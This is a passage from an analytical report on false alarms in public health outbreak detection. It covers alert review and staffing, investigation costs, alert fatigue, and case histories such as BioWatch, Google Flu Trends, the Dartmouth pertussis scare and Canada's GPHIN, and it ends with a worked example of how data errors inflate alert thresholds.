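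Staff were more than three times as likely to review a poison-centre alert as an emergency department one, but the poison-centre alerts they reviewed were only about one and a half times as likely to lead to action. If the 11,143 unread emergency department alerts were as likely to need action as the ones staff read, about 1,800 of them needed it. The real number is probably much lower, because staff presumably opened the alerts that looked most serious. Samoff and colleagues could have improved this estimate by reviewing a random sample of the unread alerts, but they did not.

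Local health departments seldom looked at the alerts directly. Samoff and colleagues interviewed 44 state and local staff. Only four of the 27 local staff had used the system's data in a recent outbreak investigation of their choice. Everyone who had used the data, at either level, had received records or reports from somebody else who used the system. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, a few extra staff sent every local department a weekly summary, and 11 of the 27 local staff used the data to manage the outbreak. The pandemic would have increased interest anyway, but local staff evidently found a summary more useful than access to thousands of alerts.

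### A trial in Ontario

In *Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response*, Rivera, Li and colleagues (2017) tested whether a standard detector and a written procedure would help local agencies use their alerts. The study ran from October 2013 to February 2015 at fifteen agencies in Ontario, Canada, all of which already monitored emergency department visits for respiratory illness.

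The researchers ranked the agencies by population, labelled them alternately 0 and 1, and tossed a coin, which made the agencies labelled 0 the control group. Alternating the labels gave both groups a similar mix of large and small agencies. One agency joined late, and a separate coin toss decided its group. The researchers later excluded a control agency that monitored only school absences, which left nine agencies in the intervention group and six in the control group.

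The new detector applied the CUSUM (cumulative sum) method to the difference between actual visits and the number expected for that season and day of the week. The agencies preferred specificity to sensitivity, so the researchers tuned the detector to average 150 days between false alarms. It raised an alert only when the running total exceeded the limit two days in a row.

Under the written procedure, staff first checked whether an error, such as duplicate or misclassified records, could explain the alert. They then looked for clustering by place, time or type of patient, and finally judged the alert's importance using other information.

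Because data transfer problems delayed the new detector's alerts by about a week, the intervention agencies also kept their old detectors. Only 212 of the trial's 1,969 alerts came from the new detector, so the trial mainly tested the procedure.

| | Intervention group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| **Alerts received** | 942 | 1,027 |
| **Checked for data errors** | 24% | 8% |
| **Checked for clustering** | 70% | 85% |
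| **Any action, October 2013 to August 2014** | 18% | 82% |
| **Any action, September 2014 to February 2015** | 58% | 38% |
| **Outbreaks detected through alerts** | 0 | 0 |

No agency detected an outbreak through any of the 1,969 alerts. Two agencies said the alerts helped reassure them that the influenza season had begun, but they based the decision on school absences and laboratory tests.

The most common action was "watchful waiting", which meant looking at the data again the next day. Many staff said they waited for a repeat alert before taking one seriously. This resembles the two-day rule that performed well in Jiang and colleagues' simulations, although the Ontario staff seem to have adopted their practice to save time.

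In the first period, the intervention agencies acted on far fewer alerts than the control agencies. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the intervention agencies may have been more selective and therefore more efficient. After adjustment for agency size, their odds of taking any action were about a fortieth of the control group's, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from less than a hundredth to about a half. When the researchers did not count watchful waiting as an action, they found no clear difference between the groups.

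The overall difference was no longer clear in the second period, and the researchers could not explain why. Staff may have followed the procedure most closely when it was new. The researchers had extended the trial because an ice storm in December 2013 disrupted reporting during the influenza peak. The following winter's influenza season was severe, with many more alerts. With only 15 agencies, a change at one or two busy ones could have shifted the percentages considerably.

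The records were unreliable. Staff may have copied and pasted entries to save time. In 38 percent of the cases where they recorded that an alert did not warrant a response, they also described a response.

The three smallest agencies each served fewer than 150,000 people. Small agencies tended to rely on a single hospital with few visits a day, so a handful of extra patients could produce an alert. They also had only part-time staff for this work and few resources for writing response procedures. In the intervention group, large agencies checked about 80 percent of their alerts for clustering, but small ones checked only 55 percent.

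The number of alerts was probably not the main problem. The average agency received about one a week in the first period and three a week in the second. Small agencies struggled to tell what an alert meant, and a written procedure could not make up for having data from only one small hospital. Rivera and colleagues ask whether an agency must serve some minimum population to use such alerts effectively. They contrast Ontario with England, where a central team screens every alert before local staff see it.

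### Shortages of staff and money

Many countries do not have the people or money to set up automated detection. Vom Felde genannt Imbusch and colleagues, who found automated detection in seven of the 26 European countries in their survey, also asked 21 national institutes about barriers to it. Fifteen named a lack of sustainable funding and resources, nine data quality and five legal mandates. Asked about specific shortages, 12 said they had particularly little funding for research knowledge and time, and eight said the same of personnel.

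The number of countries with automated detection has changed little since a 2010 review, which counted five. Sweden has since lost its system, because staff had not rebuilt it after a software upgrade in 2022. Austria gained one with the help of a data scientist hired during the COVID-19 pandemic. These examples suggest that a country's ability to keep a working detector can depend on one or two specialists.

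All 21 institutes said they would act on an alert, but the survey did not measure how often they did so or how long it took. Vom Felde genannt Imbusch and colleagues recommend studying the workload in routine practice.

In the United States, state health departments employed 5,706 epidemiologists in early 2024, the most on record, according to CSTE's *2024 Epidemiology Capacity Assessment*. The departments wanted 2,537 more, but expected to lose about 1,020 positions as pandemic funding ended. The federal government paid for 84 percent of their epidemiology personnel. The Big Cities Health Coalition (2024) found that 35 large city departments needed 755 more epidemiologists, an increase of 41 percent. Both estimates come from organisations that represent health departments and so have an interest in showing a shortage.

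Federal cuts since 2025 have made matters worse. The CDC has about 30 percent fewer employees than before, according to a union-backed analysis in CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency* (2026). In October 2026 a union said the agency was also slower to hire than other federal health agencies, according to ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026).

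Local departments also depend on federal money. In Trust for America's Health's *Underfunded and Under Strain* (2026), Baltimore's health commissioner, Michelle Taylor, says about 38 percent of the city department's $200 million budget is federal. She says departments normally had six months to a year to prepare for a cut, which gave them time to train staff to cover one another's work.

None of these figures shows how many people handle alerts. Glancing at every national alert would take 73 full-time staff, equal to only 1.3 percent of the state epidemiologists. But fewer than half of those epidemiologists work on infectious diseases, and those who do also have to investigate the cases and outbreaks that doctors report. The number of alerts may also grow. CDC's *Advancing Syndromic Surveillance Through Connection* (2026), on a symposium held that February, lists new approaches to local alerting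 among the main themes and reports momentum towards more automated systems.

### What it costs to investigate an alert

Few researchers have measured the cost of investigating an alert. The best figures come from Ding, Sauerborn and colleagues (2015), in *A cost-effectiveness analysis of three components of a syndromic surveillance system*. They studied a pilot system in four rural Chinese counties that collected symptoms from clinics and hospitals, absences from primary schools, and medicine sales from pharmacies. They used questionnaires and timesheets to estimate the time staff spent on each task, then valued that time using staff salaries.

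The pilot cost 1,086,455 yuan (about $172,000) a year to run. Verifying alerts accounted for 8,397 yuan ($1,330) of that, or 0.8 percent. The pilot produced 40 alerts in 15 months, so each cost roughly 260 yuan ($42) to verify. Five proved to be outbreaks: two of influenza, two of chickenpox and one of mumps.

At that price, the alerts were well worth checking. One in eight was real, so by the rule that compares *C* with *L*, checking them paid off if finding an outbreak averted more than about $340 in losses. The pilot as a whole is harder to justify. It cost about $43,000 for each outbreak it found, mostly for data collection and overheads, and all the outbreaks were of mild diseases.

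However, $42 is too low even for rural China. Jiangxi province had 36 of the 40 alerts, and the only verification cost recorded there was the researchers' time. The figure excludes the cost of local health staff, even though they and the surveillance sites took preventive measures after 23 of the alerts. In American systems, software collects most of the data automatically, so checking alerts probably accounts for a larger share of the cost.

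*Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City* (Balter, Weiss and colleagues, 2005) shows why a full investigation can take so long. An analyst and a physician decided together how far to pursue each alert. Staff might begin by reading the list of patients, calling emergency departments and comparing other data, such as medicine sales. If they were still concerned, they asked the hospitals for that morning's patient logs. Eight hospitals could send them electronically. The rest photocopied their paper logbooks, blacked out the names and faxed the pages, and health department staff then coded the entries by hand.

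A diagnosis took even longer, because most patients had gone home before the alert appeared. In February 2004, the city's emergency departments recorded 1,803 visits for vomiting over two days, compared with an expected 1,487. Staff sent 20 specimen kits to five clinics and received samples from ten children, but many of the samples were unusable. The results arrived on 24 March and showed norovirus in four samples. By then, investigations of other outbreaks had already suggested that norovirus was going around the city.

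Balter and colleagues also examined what it would have taken to detect an outbreak at a school where about 150 children fell ill. Of these, 65 went to a hospital that was not part of the system. When the researchers added that hospital's data, the usual analysis produced only weak alerts that staff would probably have ignored. Analysing school-age children separately produced much stronger alerts, but running analyses for each age group and combination of symptoms would have added 296 alerts a year to the existing average of about 86. The additional alerts would have been of almost no benefit to the city in this case, because an emergency doctor reported the outbreak on the day it happened.

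Neither study gives the number of hours per investigation. New York's staff documented only 20 of their 236 stomach-illness alerts in writing, so nobody could work out the hours from their files. A National Academies committee tried to estimate the cost of an "enhanced national surveillance system" for the United States, but no definition of such a system existed, so the committee had to estimate the cost of broad categories of improvement instead.

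Nobody appears to have measured what work staff put aside to investigate alerts. An hour spent on a false alarm does far more harm if it delays tracing a tuberculosis patient's contacts than if it delays tidying a database. To find out what is displaced, researchers would need to compare how staff spend their time on days with few alerts and days with many, and see which tasks are late or unfinished. Without that comparison, an agency can use salary figures to estimate what the time cost, but not the effect of delaying other work.

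### Fatigue, overload or a reasonable choice?

Alert fatigue, a decline in attention after many unimportant alerts, is a common explanation for ignored alerts. Staff may also ignore alerts because they have correctly judged that the source is hardly ever right, or because they have more alerts than they have time to review. The remedy depends on the cause, since hiring people helps with overload but would waste money if the alerts are not worth reading.

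New York's experience supports the idea that ignoring alerts can be reasonable. From November 2001 to August 2004, the city's system produced 138 alerts for local clusters of stomach illness, and staff could not link any of them to an outbreak. Another 98 alerts were citywide, and three-quarters came during the usual seasonal waves of norovirus and rotavirus. In the same period, the health department investigated 49 outbreaks that it had learned about in other ways, and the system had detected none of them. In 36 of these outbreaks, few or no patients had gone to an emergency department, so paying more attention to the alerts would not have helped.

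A system that monitored emergency calls for signs of contaminated water had a similar record. According to *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination*, it produced 85 alerts between January 2008 and May 2009, all of them false. Public health staff said that five a month was too many, and the developers made the rules stricter. Five alerts a month would hardly overload anyone, so the complaint was probably more about the system never having been right than about the workload. Data reviewers at Carnegie Mellon University likewise abandoned alerts that they found unhelpful.

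Such a judgement can persist after the facts behind it have changed, because staff who stop opening alerts cannot notice that the detector has improved or that an unusual alert deserves attention. In the national data, the meningococcal exposure was on a list that many practitioners had good reason to ignore.

Samoff and colleagues attribute the ignored alerts in North Carolina to overload, since the emergency departments alone produced about 41 alerts a day. Whether they are right depends on how long a review takes. Reviewing all 15,819 alerts would have taken about 1,300 hours a year at five minutes each, which is less than one full-time job, or 7,900 hours at 30 minutes each, which is about four. The 13 epidemiologists also had other duties, and nobody measured how much time they had left. They may therefore have ignored some alerts because they judged them not worth reading.

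Direct evidence of fatigue itself is much scarcer. To demonstrate it, researchers would have to find that the same people, with the same amount of time, pay less attention to equally good alerts as the months pass. The Ontario trial followed agencies over time. Between its two periods, the share of alerts that staff checked for clustering fell from 97 to 77 percent in the control group, as one would expect from fatigue, but rose from 62 to 77 percent in the intervention group. The number of alerts and the severity of influenza also changed, so both trends are weak evidence about attention.

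County staff in China kept answering nearly all their alerts for years, even though very few of the count-based ones led to a confirmed outbreak. This is also evidence against a simple theory of alert fatigue. Li and colleagues worried about morale, which suggests that the work was wearing, but nobody tested whether staff became worse at recognising real outbreaks. An agency could test this by adding realistic mock alerts at intervals and seeing whether staff still recognised them.

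Doctors and nurses also receive large numbers of automated warnings. *Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings* describes a cancer care system that produced 36,838 alerts from patients' answers to questionnaires, slightly more than the American surveillance programme produces in a week. But 501 staff in 191 teams shared them, and the median team inbox received only 35, whereas a surveillance unit may have a few people to handle thousands of alerts.

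Hospital warnings can also be far more accurate. *Construction and effectiveness evaluation of a knowledge-based infectious disease monitoring* describes software that warned doctors at a Chinese hospital when a patient might have an infectious disease. The software gave 12,027 warnings in a year, and doctors judged only 1.56 percent of them invalid. Most of the warnings that doctors reported were for COVID-19 patients who had already tested positive.

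A doctor who receives a warning like that can examine the patient, order another test and soon learn whether the warning was right. An epidemiologist who receives an outbreak alert usually has a higher count than expected and no particular patient to examine, and often can't find out whether there was an outbreak. Hospital research can therefore suggest that repeated false warnings make people less attentive, but it can't show how quickly this happens in a health department or how many false alarms its staff can tolerate.

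## Case histories of false alarms and failed warnings

Most false alarms take a few minutes or hours of someone's time and leave little trace. A few have had much larger consequences, and auditors, scientists and journalists have reconstructed what happened. Their accounts describe effects that alert counts leave out, such as what officials do when an alert seems to point to a terrorist attack.

### BioWatch and the harmless bacteria

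The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up BioWatch in 2003, after the anthrax letters of 2001, to detect an airborne attack before people fell ill. According to *Biosurveillance* (2015), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, about 600 collectors in more than 30 areas draw air through filters, which workers usually take to a public health laboratory once a day. The laboratory tests the filters with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect.

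The laboratory first runs one test for each of five threat agents. If a test is positive, staff run several more for other stretches of the same agent's DNA. If those are positive too, staff declare a "BioWatch Actionable Result", the program's form of alert. The declaration can come 12 to 36 hours after the collector catches the agent. A local committee of health officials and first responders then works with DHS to decide whether the public is in danger.

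From 2003 to 2014, laboratories declared 149 of these results. None had any link to an attack or a threat to public health.

| Years | Alerts | Changes to the program |
|---|---|---|
| **2003–2004** | 27 | First collectors in 20 metropolitan areas |
| **2005–2006** | 13 | Expansion to more than 30 areas |
| **2007–2010** | 90 | End of testing for *Brucella* in March 2008 |
| **2011** | 14 | Stricter definition of a positive test from August |
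| **2012** | 5 | New tests, including one for harmful *Francisella* in December |
| **2013–2014** | 0 | |

All 149 alerts came from the tests for two bacteria, *Brucella* and *Francisella tularensis*. Most were for *F. tularensis*, which causes tularaemia, or rabbit fever. Experts attribute these to a harmless relative that lives in the environment and shares some of its DNA. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to look for such relatives in city air, so the tests' developers did not know how common they were.

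DHS officials denied that these alarms were false positives, because the system had detected something real, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). Their description of the chemistry was fair, but it made no difference to the committees that had to decide whether a city was under attack.

Laboratories declared 122 alerts from 2005 to 2014, all of them false because there were no attacks. The tests were still extremely specific by the standards of outbreak detection. If 600 collectors each produced one filter a day, laboratories tested about 2.2 million filters, and about one in 18,000 led to a false alert.

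### What officials did about the alerts

In 2005, a false alarm in Washington led officials to consider closing the National Mall. In the cases the Los Angeles Times describes, health authorities decided to disregard the alert, sometimes after hours of tense discussion.

The record supports their caution. With 149 false alarms and no real attacks, the chance that an average alert was real is below about 2 percent, with 95 percent confidence. McBrien and colleagues' figures for anthrax would justify giving antibiotics to a whole region only if that chance were much higher, at roughly 8 percent.

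The average can also mislead, because none of the alerts was for anthrax. After 12 years without a false alarm from the anthrax test, a positive result would have been far more credible than another one for *Francisella*. An official who had learned to expect harmless bacteria might not have made that distinction during a conference call.

The discussions after each BioWatch alert probably cost little. If each alert occupied 30 people for four hours, the 149 alerts took about 18,000 hours, or nine years of one person's work. BioWatch's budget was nearly $87 million in 2015 alone, but most of that money would have been needed even without false alarms, because someone still has to collect and test the filters. The larger danger was that officials would wrongly close a city centre, or dismiss a real attack because the previous alerts had all been false.

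### Did the new tests solve the problem?

The alerts stopped after DHS changed the tests, and chance is a poor explanation. Even if the true rate had been four a year, the lowest annual count before the changes, the probability of two years without an alert would be only about 1 in 3,000. GAO considers the drop consistent with better specificity but did not analyse how much each change contributed.

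Some of the drop could also reflect lower sensitivity. PCR roughly doubles the target DNA in each cycle, and the laboratory counts a sample as negative if the DNA is not detectable after a set number of cycles. The stricter definition in 2011 reduced that number. With three fewer cycles, for example, a sample would need about eight times as much DNA to test positive. This prevents positive results from faint traces of harmless bacteria, but the laboratory could also miss faint traces of an attack.

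DHS could not test BioWatch by releasing anthrax over a city, so it relied on laboratory chambers, killed bacteria and harmless substitutes. Its officials said that BioWatch could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but GAO found that they had never specified how sensitive the equipment must be to do so. They had computer models of attacks and separate test results, but no analysis that combined the two. Without that analysis, DHS could count the false alarms but could not estimate the system's benefit.

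The improvement may not last either, because bacteria evolve and scientists keep discovering new relatives. For this reason, a National Academies report that the audit cites recommends regularly checking the tests against an updated collection of bacteria.

### A replacement built on anomaly detection

A result that arrives after 36 hours is too late to keep people out of a contaminated station, so DHS spent years trying to build something faster. Its first attempt was a "laboratory in a box" that would analyse the air every four to six hours. That project ended in 2014 because the benefits did not justify the cost. The second attempt added sensors that react to airborne particles within moments. DHS abandoned it in September 2018, partly because the sensors gave so many false alarms.

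The third attempt, Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21), began in 2019 and kept the sensors but added machine learning. According to GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), the sensors shine ultraviolet light on particles and detect the glow that biological material gives off. The software had to distinguish biological weapons from pollen, soil and diesel exhaust, which can glow in the same range.

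BD21's designers planned software that would learn what was normal at each location, accounting for weather and other data, and raise an alert only when the air departed from that baseline. First responders would then go to the site and test a sample with a portable device, and a laboratory would confirm the result. DHS hoped to cut the total time to between four and nine hours.

To train the software, the developers collected outdoor data in 12 areas and added simulated releases of dangerous agents to the data, according to GAO. As with simulated outbreaks, they had to anticipate the conditions the software would face, including construction and unusual weather. Nobody had used such software to detect biological agents in a civilian city before, and GAO concluded that it was too early to tell whether it would reduce false alarms enough.

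False alarms would have had to fall enormously. Suppose 600 sensors each made one decision every ten minutes, or 86,400 a day in total. Software that was correct on 99.99 percent of harmless readings would still raise about nine false alarms a day, compared with BioWatch's 149 in 12 years. Each false alarm could send a team to a railway station or an office building.

In a November 2020 draft study for DHS, the Institute for Defense Analyses similarly warned that false alerts might make the system unacceptable to local agencies because of the cost and staff involved, at least if collectors took samples only after an alert. Outdoors, that design also had the highest expected casualties because it would miss too many attacks. The design with the lowest expected casualties used the software but collected air continuously.

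DHS chose continuous collection and decided to start indoors, with workers still retrieving the samples every day. This was a sensible precaution, since staff could compare the new alerts with an established test. But it also meant that laboratory work would not fall as expected, and local agencies would have had to handle the new alerts on top of their existing workload, at least at first.

The portable devices helped less than DHS had hoped. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that an assessment had advised against them, partly because officials would not order an evacuation until a laboratory had confirmed the attack. According to GAO, Johns Hopkins researchers who assessed the second attempt also recommended against using them. Preparing a clean sample in the field proved impractical, and health officials and first responders worried that the user's skill would affect the result.

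BD21 was also meant to detect new or altered organisms, but PCR only finds DNA that someone has designed a test for. If the software flagged an unfamiliar organism, a negative PCR result would not show that the alert was false. Staff would need slower and broader analysis to find out, and officials would have to decide whether to keep a building open in the meantime.

### BioWatch in 2026

BD21 never replaced BioWatch. DHS postponed its main decisions on the project in November 2021 and at one point put all of it on hold while assessing its capabilities, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*. GAO reported that, as of March 2024, DHS had still not shown that it was assessing whether the technology was ready before making key purchasing decisions. GAO had recommended in 2015 that DHS establish what BioWatch could detect before paying for upgrades, but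 eventually closed that recommendation as "not implemented".

The office that ran BioWatch no longer exists in its old form. Coyle (2026) reports in *DHS CWMD Office to Close* that the 2026 DHS spending law led to the transfer of the office's staff and functions to other parts of the department. BioWatch itself has continued. DHS invited applications for an expected $10 million in local funding (*Homeland Security BioWatch Program*, 2026), and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would keep funding the program, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and technology professionals.

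DHS has also resumed its search for better algorithms. In September 2026, its science directorate announced plans for large investments and new testing sites (Wilkinson, 2026, *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*). In November, it named eight finalists in a prize contest worth nearly $1 million. They are developing software to find known and unknown threats in metagenomic data, which cover the genetic material from everything in a sample (Newsroom America, 2026, *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists in $1 Million*).

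Reading more of an organism's DNA could prevent some false alarms, since it makes it easier to tell a dangerous species from a harmless relative. But city air contains many organisms that nobody has catalogued, and software that searches for unknown threats has to separate the dangerous ones from the rest. New testing sites would be especially useful if DHS measured false alarms there over many months and in different seasons before asking local agencies to respond to alerts.

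### BioSense and the states

The CDC began developing BioSense, its national syndromic surveillance system, in 2003. Hospitals sent data directly to the CDC, which looked for unusual patterns that might indicate an attack or an outbreak. Some hospital leaders were reluctant to take part. Members of Congress and state and local officials questioned the system's cost and usefulness, and false alerts were one of the concerns.

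The design separated the people who saw an alert from those who could explain it. An analyst in Atlanta could see that visits for stomach illness had risen in a distant city, but local staff were more likely to know that a hospital had changed its software or that norovirus was already going around. Local staff would also have to call the hospital, so a false alarm made much more work for them than for the CDC.

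The redesign, which the CDC introduced in late 2011 as BioSense 2.0, gave each participating state its own secure area in a shared online system and let it decide what to share with others. The system's purpose also expanded beyond looking for the first sign of an attack. Health departments could use the data to follow influenza, the effects of a natural disaster or, later, lung injuries from vaping. These uses depend less on alerts, because staff already know what they are looking for.

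False alarms remained a problem after the redesign. Staff frequently ignore alerts from the national version of ESSENCE, which BioSense's successor hosts. But the redesign made the data useful on ordinary days, so the system's value no longer depended mainly on whether its alerts were right.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, compared 50 million common search terms with the CDC's records of doctor visits and selected the 45 that matched them most closely. The estimates were ready within about a day, while the CDC's figures took one or two weeks.

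Google Flu Trends made its first serious error in spring 2009, when a new strain of influenza caused a pandemic outside the usual season and the model missed much of the first wave. Google revised the model that autumn, and its later errors were overestimates. In the winter of 2012–2013, it estimated about twice as many doctor visits for influenza-like illness as the CDC recorded. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

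"The Parable of Google Flu" identified two main causes of Google Flu Trends' errors. The first was that the developers had built the original model by comparing 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points. Among that many terms, some will match the rise and fall of influenza by coincidence. The developers had to remove terms about high school basketball, for example, because its season coincides with flu season. This is the multiple-testing problem again, but it occurred while the developers were choosing the model, so correcting the threshold for alerts would not have helped.

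The other cause was changes to Google's own search engine. The company began suggesting related searches, and then showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. These changes probably increased flu searches even when no more people were ill. Google blamed heavy news coverage, which may have contributed in 2012–2013 but can't easily explain two years of overestimates.

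A simple forecast from three-week-old CDC data was more accurate than Google's estimate. Combining the two was more accurate still, so the searches did contain useful information. The mistake was to rely on them without regularly correcting the model against doctor visits.

The cost of Google Flu Trends' overestimates is hard to establish. The program estimated how much flu there was, and an overestimate did not oblige anyone to investigate a particular hospital. A clinic that believed the figures could have ordered too much medicine or scheduled too many staff, but the CDC's own figures were available a week or two later and could have corrected the error. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015 and offered the search data to researchers instead.

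An agency whose alerts depended on the same model would have fared much worse. If it had set its threshold for the model's early output, a lasting upward error could have kept the count above that threshold for most of the winter. Every region could have raised an alert at once, and staff who compared regions would have seen no disagreement to suggest an error.

### A whooping cough outbreak without whooping cough

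In spring 2006, doctors at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire suspected that a colleague with a persistent cough had whooping cough. The episode is a rare documented case of a false alarm that led to a full response, although no outbreak detector was involved.

The disease can kill infants, so the hospital acted quickly. Kolata (2007) reported in *Faith in Quick Test Leads to Epidemic That Wasn't* that nearly 1,000 health workers took a rapid PCR test and stayed off work until they had their results. The hospital told 142 people that they appeared to have the disease. Thousands received antibiotics or a vaccine, and the hospital closed some beds, including some in intensive care.

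About eight months later, the hospital told its staff that the outbreak had been a false alarm. Laboratories had failed to grow the whooping cough bacterium from any patient. Most of the workers had probably had ordinary respiratory infections, such as colds.

The hospital's testing produced much of the evidence that seemed to justify its response. About 14 percent of the workers tested positive. If a test gives false positives for 14 percent of people with coughs, it will produce one or two apparent cases among ten of them and about 140 among 1,000. Each apparent case made the outbreak look more serious and gave the hospital a reason to test more people. More testing could not correct the mistake because the hospital kept using the same test.

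If each of the 1,000 workers missed only one day, the hospital lost about four years of one person's work, not counting closed beds, drugs and worry. The $42 that Ding and colleagues calculated for verifying an alert in rural China is tiny by comparison. The cost of false alarms therefore depends much more on how far the response goes before the error is found than on how often the detector raises them.

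The CDC described this episode and similar ones in Massachusetts and Tennessee in *Outbreaks of Respiratory Illness Mistakenly Attributed to Pertussis* (2007). It advised doctors to confirm suspected outbreaks by culturing the bacterium from at least some patients. A culture can take up to two weeks, too long to leave a sick worker caring for infants. But the hospital could have isolated the first patients at once, sent samples for culture, and reconsidered the wider response when the results came back negative.

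### Canada's silent alert system

An agency can also eliminate false alarms by no longer sending alerts. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which dates from the late 1990s, uses software to collect news from around the world, and its analysts search that news for unusual outbreaks. It became well known for finding early reports of SARS in China. When analysts judged an event important, the network could alert health officials in Canada and abroad, including at WHO.

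In July 2020, the Globe and Mail reported that Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network had sent more than 1,500 alerts over the previous decade, about three a week, but none after May 2019. Managers had begun to require approval from senior officials before an alert could go out. Analysts told the newspaper that the government had shifted their attention from foreign outbreaks towards domestic matters.

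The network was therefore not sending alerts when COVID-19 appeared, and a 2021 audit of pandemic preparedness by the Auditor General of Canada found that it had issued none about the new virus. An independent review panel, also reporting in 2021, found that the network's analysts did see news of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on the night of 30 December 2019 and included it in a report to Canadian officials the next morning. The panel found no evidence that they could have detected the outbreak earlier.

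The missing alert probably made little difference to what the world knew, because WHO learned of the Wuhan cases from other sources on 31 December. In Canada, the decisions after detection may have mattered more. The Auditor General found that the government did not properly consider the possibility of a pandemic in its risk assessments, and it rated the risk to Canada as low until mid-March 2020. Officials would have judged an earlier alert by the same method.

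Stopping the alerts saved the network's analysts little work, because they still had to read the news and three alerts a week is a small number for an international service. It mainly saved work for the people who received the alerts. Foreign agencies lost a source of warnings and may not have noticed, since an alert system that has closed down looks the same from outside as one that has found nothing. The network resumed its alerts in August 2020.

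### Losses and successes that nobody records

These cases are a poor guide to how often false alarms do serious harm. They are on record because each was large or embarrassing enough to attract an audit, a newspaper investigation or a scientific paper. A useless alert that takes up 20 minutes of an epidemiologist's time attracts none of these, though many such alerts together may use more resources than one notorious mistake.

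Successes can be just as hard to see. If an early alert leads a nursing home to isolate two patients and nobody else falls ill, there may be no outbreak to write about, and no one can be certain that the illness would have spread without the alert.

Some benefits of a detection program do not depend on accurate alerts. Local officials quoted in an opinion piece in The Hill said that BioWatch's committees were the only place where Seattle's health and public safety leaders met regularly. The writer credits that group with being the first to detect COVID-19 in the United States. That claim is doubtful, because the air samplers did not find the virus and the first confirmed American patient was a traveller who went to a clinic north of the city. Regular meetings could still have helped officials respond. An audit that counted only BioWatch's alerts would leave out that benefit, although officials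 could also meet regularly without 600 air samplers.

A more recent GAO report on detecting emerging diseases draws on a panel of 18 experts who met in April and May 2025. According to CIDRAP's *GAO to HHS*, the experts want federal agencies to expand wastewater monitoring and make more use of AI, which could produce many more alerts. They also recommend evaluating whether surveillance systems are worth their cost. To judge this, agencies would need to record the time spent on ordinary alerts and what came of them, as well as investigate the few that become scandals.

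## Faulty and deliberately falsified data

Some false alarms result from wrong data. Nearly all the documented examples are accidents, such as a hospital sending the same file twice. Forged data could also cause false alarms, and the forger could choose when and where they occur.

### Ordinary reporting errors

Duplicate records are hard to remove completely. *Establishment of Outbreak Thresholds for Hepatitis A in South Africa* estimates that the process for finding duplicates and checking completeness in the country's laboratory data is about 80 to 90 percent accurate.

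Records can also arrive late or not at all. Alabama's hospital data reached ESSENCE up to several days late, which made the system useless for daily alerts, according to CDC's *Alabama Department of Public Health–Syndromic Surveillance*. Some hospitals stopped sending data, and staff had to track incoming files to find out.

Lost data can do far more harm than a false alarm. In autumn 2020, a spreadsheet error in England kept nearly 16,000 positive COVID-19 tests from contact tracers for several days. *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020) reports that infections and deaths then rose sharply in the areas with the most missing cases, and associates the error with more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 deaths. Even if the true figures were a tenth of that, the error did more harm than all 149 of BioWatch's false alarms combined.

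Changes in diagnostic codes can look like changes in disease. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) examined insurance claims for more than 18 million people and found that some categories rose or fell by at least 20 percent immediately after the United States adopted a new edition of its codes in October 2015. In October 2020, three new codes replaced a single code for poisoning by fentanyl and similar drugs, according to *Analysis of trends and usage of ICD-10-CM discharge diagnosis codes for poisonings*. A program that still searched only for the old code would have shown these poisonings falling to almost nothing.

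CDC's *How Data Quality Filters Work* warns that newly added hospitals can also distort trends. If a county's data come from two hospitals of equal size and a third of the same size joins, counts rise by half. A detector with a seven-day baseline might then give false alarms for about a week, while one that compares this year with the previous five could give them for years. If a hospital leaves, the drop in counts can hide an outbreak for just as long.

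The COVID-19 pandemic left years of unusual data in many baselines, so *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks*, a Brazilian study, used baselines of only eight or 12 weeks. But a slow outbreak can become part of such a short baseline before it triggers an alert. *Development and assessment of a hospital admissions-based syndromic surveillance system for COVID-19* describes an Ontario system that compared hospital admissions in 2020 with those in 2018 and 2019. The system had to leave out hospitals without complete data for both years, and a fixed baseline becomes less relevant over time.

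### How one error can raise a threshold

The historical limits method, which the CDC has used since 1989, compares the latest four weeks with 15 earlier periods. These are the same four weeks, the four weeks before and the four weeks after, in each of the last five years. *Outbreak detection algorithms for seasonal disease data* gives the rule, which amounts to raising an alert if the new count exceeds

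*U* = *μ* + 2*σ*,

where *μ* is the mean of the past counts and *σ* is their standard deviation.

Suppose the 15 past counts are 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12 and 13, and someone loads one period's file four times, turning a 10 into a 40. The table compares the effect on this rule with the effect on a threshold at the 90th percentile, which is the second-highest of the 15 counts. The last column shows what happens if the file is instead missing and the program records a zero.

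| | Correct data | One 10 becomes 40 | One 10 becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean** | 10.0 | 12.0 | 9.3 |
| **Standard deviation** | 1.6 | 7.9 | 3.1 |
| **Mean plus two standard deviations** | 13.3 | 27.8 | 15.5 |
| **90th percentile** | 12 | 13 | 12 |

After the duplicate error, an outbreak of 25 cases, two and a half times the usual number, would exceed the percentile threshold but not the one based on the mean and standard deviation. The error adds only 2 to the mean, but it makes the standard deviation almost five times as large, because the standard deviation depends on squared distances from the mean. The missing file lowers the mean but still raises the second threshold, because it increases the standard deviation.

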